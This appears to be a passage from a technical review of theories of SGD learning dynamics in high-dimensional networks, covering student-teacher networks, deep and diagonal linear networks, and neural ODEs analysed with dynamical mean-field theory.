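For networks with few hidden units, Goldt and colleagues obtain closed equations for training both layers from the ordinary overlaps within and between student and teacher, together with the second-layer weights. When they trained only the first layer of a sigmoidal student with more hidden units than its teacher, the extra units fitted label noise. For small steps and weak noise, the final error is proportional to $\eta_0(K-M+M/\sqrt3)$, where $K$ and $M$ are the numbers of student and teacher units. With a two-unit teacher, a five-unit student therefore ends with 3.6 times the error of a two-unit student. When both layers were trained, larger sigmoidal students had the same error as smaller ones or less.

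Describing the training of wide networks requires functions of two times. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) analyzes the limit in which the number of inputs, the width of the hidden layers and the batch size grow in proportion. Each hidden layer has one correlation function for the signals passing forward and one for the error signals passing backward, along with response functions. Another correlation function, for the difference between the target weights and the network's overall linear map, gives the test loss. The dynamics have memory even when every batch is new, because the random initial weight matrices affect every later step, much as a fixed training set does.

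Their equations include two ways of scaling the output. One keeps the features nearly fixed, and as the network becomes wider, it approaches a linear model and its best learning rate increases. The other lets the features move, and wider networks then learn faster while the best learning rate stays about the same. For data with power-law variances, letting the features move can also improve the exponent of the loss curve.

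For diagonal linear networks trained on a fixed data set, Nishiyama and Imaizumi obtain correlation and response functions for the weights and the residuals. The Gaussian noise and the memory term arise as they do in linear regression, but the equation for a typical weight is nonlinear, so the weight is no longer Gaussian.

García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, treat the same kind of network with fresh examples. They derive a deterministic partial differential equation whose solution gives the loss, the average curvature and many other statistics. A short list of averages does not satisfy a closed set of equations here, because the speed of each weight depends on its own size. Their theorem requires Gaussian inputs with a diagonal covariance whose total variance grows in proportion to $N$. If it grew more slowly,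 the sampling noise might vanish under their choice of step size, as in the steep-spectrum example.

Even when the features are fixed, describing the learning dynamics can require a whole distribution. *Scaling Limit* (2017) tracks the joint distribution of target and learned weights in online regression with a penalty on the weights. In a large model, this distribution obeys a deterministic equation, and each weight evolves as if by SGD on its own one-dimensional problem.

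*Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (Urbani, 2026) extends the method to neural ordinary differential equations, which replace a network's layers with continuous motion of a state vector. The state moves under a random force that depends on a control vector $\theta$. The student is given the initial and final states of a teacher system, and adjusts $\theta$ by online SGD to match the teacher's control vector $\theta^*$. The theory needs two time variables, one for the motion of the state and one for training. In training time, the remaining order parameters are summary statistics of the control vector, such as its overlap with $\theta^*$. Urbani calculates how they change at each training step by applying dynamical mean-field theory to the state as it moves forward and to the error signal as it travels backward.
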